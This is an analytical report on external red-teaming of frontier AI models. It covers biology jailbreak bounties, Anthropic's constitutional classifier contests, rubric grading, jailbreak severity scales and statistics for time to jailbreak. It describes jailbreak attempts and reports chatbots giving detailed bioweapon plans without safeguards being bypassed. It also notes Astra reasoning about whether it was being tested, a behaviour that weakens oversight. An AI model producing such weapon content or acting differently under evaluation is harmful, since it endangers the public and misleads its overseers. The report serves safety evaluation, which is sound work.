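An invited group is useful for identifying which risks to worry about. OpenAI's GPT-4 team covered many subjects, but each member did at most a week's work. For a sustained attack on a model's defences, an organisation that has tested the developer's previous models is probably better, because it already knows how the safeguards work and what the developer counts as a violation. But that familiarity can also lead testers to reuse the methods that worked last time and keep missing the same weakness.

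If a system card names a government team, that doesn't necessarily mean anyone tested the model for weapons instructions. According to OpenAI, by late 2025 CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating the abilities of the company's models in areas that included chemistry and biology. But when CAISI red-teamed ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, it was looking for security flaws in the product.

#### The biology bounties

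OpenAI announced two biology bounties in 2025 with nearly the same rules, one for ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI, *Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025) and one for GPT-5 (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). The first entrant to find a single prompt that made the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting from a fresh conversation, would win $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would win $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial success. For GPT-5, the prompt also had to avoid setting off OpenAI's moderation system.

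OpenAI invited people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers and also took applications, which asked people for a brief account of their track record and a 150-word plan. Everyone accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with the company. Participants would therefore break the agreement by saying publicly whether they had succeeded or how long they had spent trying.

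To win the $25,000 top prize, a tester needed one prompt that unlocked all ten questions, which is a stricter standard than the usual meaning of a universal jailbreak. A prompt that unlocked nine would not win, even though it would work on most questions in real use and an attacker could use a second prompt for the tenth. An unclaimed top prize therefore doesn't mean that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

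The size of the prize also limits how hard people are likely to try. If an expert could earn $100 an hour elsewhere, about what OpenAI paid its GPT-4 testers, and thinks they have a one-in-ten chance of winning the $25,000 prize, the attempt is worth $2,500 to them on average, or 25 hours of work. The money alone doesn't justify months of effort, though some people will work much longer than 25 hours out of curiosity or public spirit.

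Both bounties came too late to affect OpenAI's decision to release the models. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent on 17 July 2025, opened bounty applications the same day, and scheduled testing to begin on 29 July, twelve days after launch. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August and scheduled testing to begin on 16 September, forty days after launch. In both bounty announcements, OpenAI acknowledged that the model was already in use. The delay matters because OpenAI had already decided, as a precaution, to treat ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

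OpenAI also announced a $25,000 biology bounty for a later model, GPT-5.5, on 23 April 2026, the day it published the model's system card, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Outsiders can read the rules and see what would count as winning, but the confidentiality terms stop them from checking what happened, so Failure First's praise of the scheme as "externally-auditable" seems too generous.

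A bounty after launch can still be worthwhile because it brings in new people and tests the product with all its layers in place, which no earlier round can fully do. But it is part of repair and maintenance, and a company shouldn't count it among the checks a model passed before release.

### The outside testing of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch. It did so because of the model's hacking ability and the risk that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had asked for. Biology was a less urgent concern, because OpenAI placed Astra in the same biological risk category as its predecessor.

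SecureBio did the outside biology testing that OpenAI describes in most detail. It measured Astra's abilities with the classifiers off, and it also checked the safeguards with a set of harmful and harmless requests. Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones, down from 99 per cent. Astra gave substantive answers to roughly one in six of the harmful requests, although SecureBio noted when it tested Sol that such answers vary a good deal in how risky they are.

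Four private red-teaming organisations did the more adversarial work. They combined human attackers with automated methods and had grey-box access that let them see blocking decisions. OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria. A qualifying jailbreak had to unlock enough prohibited content, and OpenAI then checked how much it reduced the model's abilities, since some jailbreaks get an answer only by making the model worse at the task.

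This is good news for OpenAI, but readers can't tell how good. OpenAI doesn't name the four organisations or disclose how many people took part, how many hours they spent, how much of that time went on biology or what it paid them. It explains which test it used to grade a jailbreak for hacking but not for biology, so the testers may have made no progress or found several partial jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria. No government team appears in the card's section on jailbreak testing. UK AISI did test Astra, but it looked at whether the model would overstep its instructions and how well people could monitor its reasoning.

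OpenAI gave more detail about its automated red-teaming. One portion used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, or almost 23 years on a single chip. Those searches found new jailbreaks for hacking, and OpenAI added protections against them. The company evidently thinks the amount of effort helps readers judge a search, so it is odd that OpenAI left out the human hours.

In its launch summary, *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI attributes its confidence in Astra's resistance to jailbreaks partly to "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing", but it doesn't name any testers or say how long they worked.

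Anthropic gave more detail in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which came out within weeks of Astra. It reported that in the hacking tests, the firm Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours attacking the model and sent more than 6,500 requests, and another firm, 10a Labs, sent about 6,700. Neither found a universal jailbreak. Trajectory Labs averaged about 88 requests an hour, so software probably sent many of them.

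Developers have some legitimate reasons to keep details of testing secret. A tester may not want criminals to know that it holds working jailbreaks, and a detailed account of what failed could save an attacker time. Disclosing how many people tested a model, and for how many hours, seems much less likely to help anyone build a weapon.

### Short of time and computing power

The exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed lasted between thirty minutes and two weeks, whereas Anthropic has assumed that a real attacker would need weeks or months of help from a model. A tester doesn't have to build the weapon, so a round can reasonably be much shorter. But if a round lasts only a few days, testers are likely to begin with techniques they already know, and they may run out of time before they learn how the new model behaves.

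The Astra card gives no times for the weapons-related testing, but it does for some other work. Apollo Research had three days, but it had fast access to a version with readable reasoning for only two of them. Astra's reasoning often included the possibility that it was in a test, in about half of the samples at the highest setting. Given this and the short window, Apollo thought the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. UK AISI also said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it couldn't finish some planned tests.

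These cases fit testers' complaints to Axios in July 2026 that they get days instead of weeks. Testers also said that larger tests now use so much computing power that building a good one can cost more than they can afford. Sharing a capped connection limits them further, especially in automated attacks, which depend on sending many requests. A team that reaches its limit on the first morning has to go back to writing prompts by hand.

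New test material can be expensive too. A company asked Chris Canal, who runs the testing firm EquiStamp, for a harder version of a hacking test, built around serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that a single flaw costs between $50,000 and $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Biology tests also need unpublished material, because a model may have seen published results in training. OpenAI used unpublished laboratory data from scientific collaborators for some of its new tests on Astra. A small outside tester might struggle to get such data.

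Apollo and UK AISI described the same shortage of time that Axios reported, and they did so in a document that OpenAI itself published, so the complaints are hard to dismiss as self-interested. Axios's account does come from a handful of people, and those who test models for a living would benefit from longer contracts and bigger budgets.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that outside testing should take place during training instead of right before release, because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any customer uses it. That argument is weaker for weapons instructions, since attackers outside the company can't use an unreleased model unless someone steals it. Starting earlier would still give biologists and jailbreakers more time, but they would have to test again near launch because the model would have changed since their first attacks.

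## What counts as obtaining dangerous instructions

OpenAI reported that four organisations had found no qualifying jailbreak in GPT-6 Astra, a result that depended on what OpenAI counted as qualifying. A tester can get a forbidden answer out of a model and still fail by the organiser's rules, even if a newspaper would count the same answer as a success.

Suppose a bakery gives its customers a chatbot and forbids it to reveal the recipes. The table lists the standards a tester might have to meet, from weakest to strongest, each with an answer that would barely meet it.

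| Standard | What the tester gets from the bakery's chatbot |
|---|---|
| No refusal | A friendly paragraph about the history of the lemon cake |
| Relevant | The main ingredients |
| Detailed | Quantities, temperatures and times, some of them wrong |
| Correct | A recipe that a pastry chef has read and approved |
| Usable | A recipe that a beginner could follow in an ordinary kitchen |
| Universal | One technique that gets usable recipes for most or all of the bakery's cakes |

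The stronger standards are harder to check. Software can detect most refusals, but it takes an expert to judge whether instructions are correct, and finding out whether a beginner could follow them requires having a beginner try. Nobody can responsibly run that last test for a weapon, so testers use a weaker standard and estimate whether a beginner could succeed.

### Where the standards come apart

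Refusals are easy enough to count regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test of 542 prompts written by specialists with doctorates. SecureBio sorts the prompts into topics that developers should restrict, topics for verified researchers, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. A refusal count would mean little without this sorting, because answering an ordinary question is not a failure. The count also goes out of date quickly. SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and in early November 2026 one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts jumped from about 37 to 57 per cent.

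Some refusals are hard to classify. In a conversation that Kevin Esvelt shared with The New York Times, ChatGPT declined a request, explained why it was dangerous, and then did much of what it had declined to do. Software that looks for the wording of a refusal would record one here, which a person who read to the end would recognize as a mistake.

A more accurate answer isn't always more useful. The anonymous Midwestern scientist who spoke to the newspaper had received 8,000 words of instructions from Google's Deep Research tool. He said they were not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent, presumably because a capable reader could correct the mistakes. Even a flawless answer may be useless to a novice who doesn't understand the vocabulary.

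Whether instructions are usable therefore depends on who would use them. The newspaper showed its transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity. One of them, the bioweapons specialist Jens Kuhn, thought some answers could help skilled biologists refine a plan of attack. Google's biologists reviewed Esvelt's conversations with its Gemini model and judged them harmless because the information was already public. Both could be right, because Kuhn considered whether an answer would help an expert, and Google considered whether it added to public information.

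In 2023 Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help with assembling a pathogen and put the unassembled biological components into test tubes, which a colleague took to a meeting at the White House. This was good evidence that at least a professional genetic engineer could obtain the parts, but it didn't show that a beginner could have assembled them.

Some organisations report a rate or a price instead of a yes or no. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, it was 6.2 per cent for biological misuse and 5.7 per cent for chemical. At 6.2 per cent, eleven independent attempts would have about an even chance of at least one break. In practice, attempts are rarely independent, because an approach that fails once against a model will probably fail again.

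FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* used a stricter standard than Gray Swan's, counting a jailbreak only if it worked reliably. A reliable jailbreak cost under $300 for each of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while testers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could do poorly on Gray Swan's measure and well on FAR.AI's if attacks on it succeeded only occasionally.

### Anthropic's classifier bounty

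Anthropic has published an unusually full account of how it turned these standards into rules when it tested constitutional classifiers, which are trained on examples that an AI model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The prototype, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too strict for everyday use because it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product.

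According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), invited red-teamers had two months to find a single jailbreak that would make the model answer ten forbidden questions in detail. The top reward was $15,000. Anthropic received 800 applications and invited the 405 people whose answers Claude 3 Opus scored highest for effort, skill and ethics. About 183 of them became active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

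#### The stand-in questions

All ten questions concerned CBRN topics, but Anthropic chose ones whose answers would not be hazardous in themselves, since it could hardly pay several hundred people to collect dangerous answers. The questions could still stand in for dangerous ones because the classifiers treated them as forbidden.

Stand-in questions show whether a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, but not what the model would have said about a real weapon or whether that answer would have been correct. The result also depends heavily on the choice of questions. Only four reports included a passing answer to the question that was hardest to get answered, while more than thirty included one to the easiest. If all ten questions had been as easy as that one, somebody might well have won the top reward.

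Anthropic sensibly recommends using questions that a real attacker would need answered. But the closer a test question is to a real attacker's, the more dangerous its answer becomes. An organiser who wants many testers therefore probably has to accept less realistic questions than one who works with a few vetted specialists.

#### Grading by rubric

Anthropic first collected answers to each question from a model without safeguards, then wrote a rubric listing the key pieces of information those answers tended to contain. An AI grader counted how many of these items appeared in a participant's answer. To pass, the answer had to contain at least half as many as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

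For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. A real attacker gets no such feedback and may not know enough science to tell a good answer from a bad one.

This method measures detail fairly well but correctness only indirectly. The rubric comes from the unguarded model's answers, so if that model makes the same mistake every time, the rubric can include the mistake and give participants credit for repeating it. An expert might catch the error, but experts are expensive, they disagree with one another, and without laboratory work they can only predict whether instructions would succeed. With a rubric, at least every participant is scored by the same standard, which is important when the organiser is paying for results.

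A rubric also gives entrants a score to aim for. Anthropic's staff read high-scoring answers and found that many contained the right terms without enough context to act on them. Others had scored well largely because they were very long. Anthropic concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers. That conclusion favors Anthropic, but it is plausible because participants were paid for scoring well on the rubric and gained nothing extra from a more useful answer.

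#### Estimating the hours

Anthropic used its usage logs to estimate how long participants had worked. It divided time into equal slots and counted every slot in which a participant sent at least one query. With ten-minute slots, for example, a participant active in twelve slots would count as having worked two hours. To set the slot length, Anthropic surveyed participants about their hours and chose the length that best matched the 69 replies. It paid $50 per reply and told participants that the payment did not depend on how many hours they reported.

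The mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, or about 26 hours for each active participant on average. Anthropic acknowledges that people may have overstated their hours, which would make the total too high. In its public announcement, Anthropic described the same work as taking more than 3,000 hours, a cautious figure close to the bottom of the interval.

#### The outcome

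Participants filed 113 reports. Anthropic excluded 28 from its analysis because they were invalid, off topic or replaced by later versions. Whether anyone succeeded depends on how detailed an answer must be and how many answers a universal jailbreak must produce.

| Detail required in each answer | Questions answered | Reports that qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Half the unguarded model's score | All ten | 0 |
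| Half the unguarded model's score | More than six | 9 |
| All of the unguarded model's detail | More than five | 0 |

Anthropic's contest rule required a universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten questions, and nobody found one that did. If answering most of the questions with half the detail is enough, as many as nine people may have found one. The true number is probably lower, because some of the nine may have relied on the padded or vague answers that Anthropic's staff found. If full detail is required, the count is again zero. Anthropic paid out $95,000, nearly all of it for jailbreak reports, so it saw some value in partial successes.

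One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated, found that a fault in how it had deployed the system was responsible, and did not count the report against the classifiers. That was fair in a study of classifiers, but a test of a product on sale should count such a report, because an attacker can exploit a fault in any part of the product.

A real attacker could also combine several jailbreaks. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions across all their reports. Anthropic used this result in a simple model of a weapons project with many steps, in which the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If partial answers are worth nothing, the chance of getting detailed answers for all the steps of a ten-step project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

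Anthropic calls the model illustrative, since it assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. The chance of success also depends on how much the attacker already knows. Someone who needs help with only three of the ten steps would have a 22 per cent chance of getting all three (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A jailbreak that is far from universal could therefore be quite valuable to an expert.

### The public demonstration

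From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by constitutional classifiers. Participants had to pass eight levels in order, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did over the next two.

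Anthropic then decided which of the four had used a universal jailbreak. It accepted one, from the team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova. It called another borderline because the entrant had needed to know part of the last answer beforehand and had reworked the method considerably for some other questions. It ruled that the remaining two did not meet the contest's definition. One of these was from Valen Tagliabue, the freelance jailbreaker, who had been the first to pass all eight levels.

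Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first entrant to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different entrants won the two prizes, and Anthropic also paid two other entrants, for a total of $55,000. An attacker with enough skill and patience can get detailed answers to all eight questions using several different jailbreaks. But someone with a universal jailbreak can also use it on further questions and share it with people who have no skill.

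The automatic grader failed to grade about 1 per cent of submissions, and about 10 per cent of those for the fourth question, apparently because the AI model it used sometimes refused to process the material. Anthropic calculated that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26 per cent of all submissions. It regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, and the number of winners stayed at four.

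Two conditions made the demonstration easier to beat than a real product with the same classifiers. Participants could check an answer with the grader immediately, whereas a real attacker would have to test it by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

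### The 2026 study

Anthropic's second study, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), used eight CBRN questions and again passed an answer if it scored at least half as much as an unguarded model's. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it got passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. Testers of the two later systems also earned a bonus for each answer that reached 75 per cent of the unguarded model's detail. For those two systems, the researchers replaced four of the questions and gave testers the old ones, with their rubrics, to practise on.

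They tested four versions of the classifiers, each on a different number of queries.

| System | Queries | High-risk jailbreaks | Hours to find, by testers' own reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 27 on average, for the four that got all eight answers |
| One classifier that reads each answer with its request | 226,000 | 2 | 100, for the one that got all eight answers |
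| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 33 on average, for all five |
| Final system, which also uses signals from inside the model | 198,000 | 1 | 30 |

The final system had the fewest high-risk jailbreaks per query, and Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to be sure. If the final system had been no better than the oldest, testers would have found between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average in 198,000 queries. They would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance, assuming the discoveries were independent. The second system had two in a similar number of queries, so comparing it with the final system gives even weaker evidence that the final system is more robust.

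Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and nobody got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail the unguarded model gave. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found no universal jailbreak capable of answering all eight. But in a footnote they define a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions in a field. The single high-risk jailbreak got answers to at least six of the eight, so it was arguably universal by that definition.

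A bounty's results also exclude attacks by people who didn't enter it. In the third system's bounty, no single jailbreak got all the questions answered in as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### David Relman's test

The Stanford microbiologist David Relman tested an unnamed company's chatbot before its release and, as far as the public knows, worked under none of these rules. One evening the chatbot gave him what The New York Times described as a detailed plan for a biological attack. The newspaper withheld the specifics.

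The New York Times does not report that Relman bypassed any safeguard. By his account, the model simply answered and volunteered things he hadn't asked about. The same article uses the word "jail-breaking" for a separate test, in which the newspaper's reporters used a known technique on ChatGPT. The newspaper would probably have used the word for Relman's test too if he had described a jailbreak, but this is an inference.

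It is also unclear which safeguards were on. If Relman had a helpful-only version, or one without classifiers, he was running a capability test. If he had the version the company meant to release, its safeguards failed against someone who wasn't attacking them, which would be worse than a jailbreak. The company added protections after his test, which would make sense in either case.

Relman's result clearly meets the three weakest standards, since the model did not refuse and its answer was relevant and detailed. It is harder to say whether the answer was correct. Relman is well qualified to judge, and the answer alarmed him, but he doesn't say in the article that the plan would have worked. The newspaper showed transcripts to other experts but doesn't say that his was among them, so the public has only the reaction of the expert who ran the test. There is no evidence on whether a novice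 could have used the answer, and one evening's conversation can't show that a technique works across a field.

Other accounts have made the result sound stronger. Wilkins's retelling for the website Futurism, *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, called the instructions "viable", which went further than The New York Times had. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told the Times that plausible-sounding text is very different from what someone would need to act. She was talking about one of Esvelt's conversations, but her distinction applies equally here. It doesn't show that Relman was wrong to be worried, because, unlike his critics, he has seen the answer.

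### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

All these standards give a yes-or-no result or a count, but developers and governments also need to compare how serious the successes are. In June 2026 CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called for a US government process to collect reports of new jailbreaks, assess their severity and decide on a response. Soon afterwards, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Quartz (2026).

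The draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, covers only hacking. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different tasks the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

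The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Otherwise, Anthropic can raise the resulting level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but cannot lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the same behaviour scores zero.

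Parts of this would apply to biology with little change. Capability gain means uplift, and breadth is close to what biology testers call universality. Anthropic notes that when an attack takes several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them, which applies to weapons work at least as much as to hacking. Discoverability would need no changes, because a technique posted on a public forum is easy to find whatever its subject.

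However, capability gain would be much harder to score, because nobody can test a weapons protocol within minutes, as a hacker or a grader can test an exploit. Anthropic lowers the score when a jailbreak produces many outputs and only an expert could pick out the good ones. Biological answers will often have this problem, but a grader without a laboratory can't easily tell how many are bad.

Level 0 would also mean something different on a biological scale. A jailbreak that reveals weapon instructions that are already public adds nothing, so it would rightly score 0. But a pathogen can't be patched the way software companies can patch a flaw like Log4Shell after it becomes known. A biological scale would have to make clear that level 0 describes only how much the jailbreak adds, and that the information may still be extremely dangerous.

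Ease of weaponisation is the axis that fits biology worst. It concerns skill with AI models, which may be most of what an attacker needs in hacking, since the model can write the attack and software can run it. A biological attacker with a perfect jailbreak would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. Under the draft's definition, a simple copy-and-paste technique could score highly even if only a handful of trained people could use the answers. A version for biology would probably need to score the practical work separately.

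The scale also doesn't cover Relman's case, because the model seems to have answered him without being jailbroken. Anyone who scored the case anyway would have to give it the top mark for discoverability, provided the released product behaved the same way.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a system for rating jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy. The system is modeled on CVSS, the software industry's standard score for security flaws.

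## What "time to jailbreak" measures

Time to jailbreak is the working time testers report between starting on a model and getting past its safeguards. It describes how hard a jailbreak was to get, while severity scales grade the jailbreak once somebody has it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work at UK AISI, Davies compares models this way but calls the measure "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. Two teams can break the same model in the same way and report very different times because they counted different things.

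### What the clock covers

A tester can measure time to jailbreak from when they get access, send the first prompt, or first read about the safeguards. The choice matters most when testers prepare. In the later rounds of Anthropic's classifier bounty, testers could practise on old questions, and leaving that practice out of an estimate would have made the reported time shorter.

Time to jailbreak is measured up to the point when the tester meets the standard for success, so a stricter standard means a longer time. Testers also differ in whether they stop when an attack first works or continue until they know it works reliably. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a field. They calculated that an attacker would need to try a candidate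 jailbreak on 103 requests to have an 80 per cent chance of recognising one that works 85 per cent of the time, with only a 5 per cent risk of accepting one that works only 75 per cent of the time.

Time to jailbreak also depends on whose hours are counted. If three people succeed after working together for four hours, the jailbreak took four hours of elapsed time but twelve hours of labour. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time and effort of "an expert red-teamer", which suggests one person's hours. The difference can be large when many people are testing. The only high-risk jailbreak of Anthropic's final classifier system took its finder 30 hours, including failed attempts, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate that all the testers together spent 1,736 hours.

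Calendar time is another measure, distinct from the amount of work done. Anthropic's public demonstration held out for five days, but hundreds of people took part, so they did far more than five days' work.

Computing time should be counted separately from human hours, because a company can run a thousand programs at once but can't easily hire a thousand experts. A tester who spends an hour writing a program and leaves it running for twelve has spent one hour or thirteen, depending on whether computing time counts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, measures the resources an attack uses by adding up the seconds each round takes and the text the models process. The survey covers automated attacks, so its measure doesn't include human hours.

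### Discovery, adaptation and reuse

The time it takes to jailbreak a model depends on whether red-teamers have to find a method themselves or can follow one that others have already worked out. Finding a new method may take much longer.

| What the tester did | What the time covers | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Inventing a technique that works on the model | The safeguards, and the tester's skill and luck |
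| Adaptation | Changing a known technique until it works | How closely the safeguards resemble earlier ones |
| Reuse | Finding a public technique and applying it | Whether the developer has blocked it yet |

In its best-known comparison, the UK AI Security Institute reports that its expert took ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in one model, and over seven hours to develop a new jailbreak for another. This comparison mixes reuse with discovery, because the ten minutes exclude the work someone else did to discover the weakness.

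Red-teamers often adapt existing attacks because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from public sources but rewrote them, because they thought the underlying idea often still works when the original wording doesn't. An experienced team also has private attacks on the developer's earlier models, and may adapt in an hour an attack that would take a newcomer weeks to invent.

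The time to jailbreak a model therefore depends partly on what people knew on the day of the test. Publishing a technique can cut everyone else's time to minutes, and a patch can push it back up, even if the testers' skill doesn't change.

### The simplest model

Suppose testers succeed at random, at a constant rate of r successes per hour of work, regardless of what they have already tried. The average time to a success is then 1/r hours, so if r is 0.02, the average is 50 hours.

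If red-teamers find jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in H hours is e^(−rH). When the average time to find one is 50 hours, a 50-hour search has about a 37 per cent chance of failing.

When testers find no jailbreak, the same formula gives a lower bound on the average time needed to find one. Setting e^(−rH), the probability of finding none, equal to 0.05 gives rH = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/H, testers would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding none, so the 95 per cent lower bound on the average time is about H/3.

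Engineers use this formula for machine parts that have not yet failed. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* applies it to 70 fans that each ran for 200 hours without failing. The total of 14,000 hours implies, with 95 per cent confidence, an average life of at least about 4,670 hours.

For Anthropic's first classifier bounty, H is an estimated 4,720 hours, which gives a lower bound of about 1,575 hours if nobody succeeded. Anthropic's interval for H runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours, so the lower bound could be anywhere from about 1,080 to 2,480 hours.

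Nobody succeeded under the contest rule, but the bound changes substantially under other rules. One success raises the divisor from 3 to about 4.7, and nine raise it to 15.7.

| What counts as a success | Successes | Lower bound on the average time |
|---|---|---|
| All ten questions answered, classifiers only | 0 | 1,575 hours |
| The same, including the report that exploited a deployment fault | 1 | 995 hours |
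| More than six questions answered | 9 | 300 hours |

The true average may be far longer than the 1,575-hour bound, and a working attack may not exist at all. But even if the average were 1,575 hours, a tester could succeed much sooner, with about a 6 per cent chance of doing so within the first 100 hours.

### Why the result is fragile

Seventy fans of the same make are much alike, and a fan learns nothing from running. Neither is true of testers.

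A bound of 1,575 hours for the bounty's participants as a whole is compatible with some of them needing only 100 hours on average. If experts who succeed at that rate had contributed one-fiftieth of the bounty's hours, and everyone else had no chance, the experts would have worked about 94 hours in total. There would still have been a 39 per cent chance of the whole programme ending without a success.

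Skill can easily make that much difference. Timm and colleagues compared 1,000 random combinations of known techniques with 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together. On Grok 4.5, 6.3 per cent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one field, against 77 per cent of the expert's, a rate about twelve times as high. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the figures were 1.8 and 46 per cent, a difference of about twenty-six times.

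Testers also learn from failure. *A New Approach to Modeling and Analyzing Security of Networked Systems* (2016) studies time to compromise, an older measure from computer security, and allows for attackers who respond to a failed attack with a stronger or faster one. The rate of success then rises during a search, though it can also fall as a tester runs out of ideas. Either way, it matters how the organisers divide the hours among testers. The bounty's 183 active testers averaged about 26 hours each. Ten people working 472 hours each would have produced the same total but might have got much further.

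Reliability engineers face a similar problem with ageing machines. The National Academies note that failure rates may change over time and that more flexible statistical models are widely available. But those models need a reasonable number of failures, and a red-teaming round may produce one or none.

The hours are uncertain. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers tested their method of estimating hours from usage logs by repeatedly fitting it to 45 of the 69 survey replies and predicting the total for the other 24. A range that should have contained the correct total 99.9 per cent of the time contained it only 90 per cent of the time, so they published that wider range as their 90 per cent range. Automated traffic mattered less, because removing queries that arrived too fast for a person to have typed changed the estimate by less than 150 hours.

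A wider range doesn't help if the testers all overstate their hours. If they typically reported 25 per cent more hours than they worked, the bound would fall from 1,575 to 1,260.

Averages taken only over successful testers are misleading. Cunningham and colleagues report averages of 27 and 33 hours for two of their systems, but these leave out everyone who tried and failed. A very strong system could have a short average because the only people who beat it were quick. Statisticians handle this with right-censoring, which records a tester who gave up after 40 hours as "more than 40". For the final system, with one high-risk jailbreak in 1,736 hours, the constant-rate model then gives an average of 1,736 hours instead of 30. With only one success, that estimate is very imprecise, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

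Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the final system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four they tested. But a minimum tends to fall as testers find more jailbreaks. If jailbreaks took 30 hours to find on average and followed the constant-rate model, the quickest of 13 would typically take little more than two hours. Testers found only one jailbreak in the final system and 13 in the oldest, so this measure favored the final system regardless of how their safeguards compared.

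### Seven hours against ten minutes

UK AISI's reported time to jailbreak rose from ten minutes to seven hours, a 42-fold increase. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" and gives no margin of error.

Researchers usually get an error bar by repeating a measurement and seeing how much the results vary. They can't do that with only one jailbreak time per model. Depending on luck, the tester might have had the right idea in the first hour or the thirtieth.

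Assuming a constant rate lets us calculate an error bar, but it is very wide. Reliability Analytics, a site with calculators for engineers, gives the example of a single failure in 100 hours, where even a 50 per cent interval for the average time to failure runs from about 40 to 350 hours. The ratio of two such estimates is even more uncertain. For an observed ratio of 42, the 95 per cent interval for the true ratio runs from about 1.1 to 1,600. If the two AI models were equally hard to break, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 5 per cent of the time.

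The two times are some evidence that the later model was harder to break, but they show almost nothing about how much harder. Even this calculation overstates what they show, because it treats applying a public technique and inventing a new one as the same task. UK AISI's expert had to invent a new technique for the later model, which is better evidence of progress than the ratio of the two times.

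### Other ways to measure the effort

Researchers most often report an attack success rate, which *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines as the fraction of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful response. The rate is easy to measure and repeat, but it depends on which attacks are included. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examines two families of attack, each with many possible settings, on three models. The share of prompts broken by at least one setting was 18 to 33 percentage points higher than the share broken by the best single setting. A real attacker can try every setting, so the rate for a single setting understates the danger.

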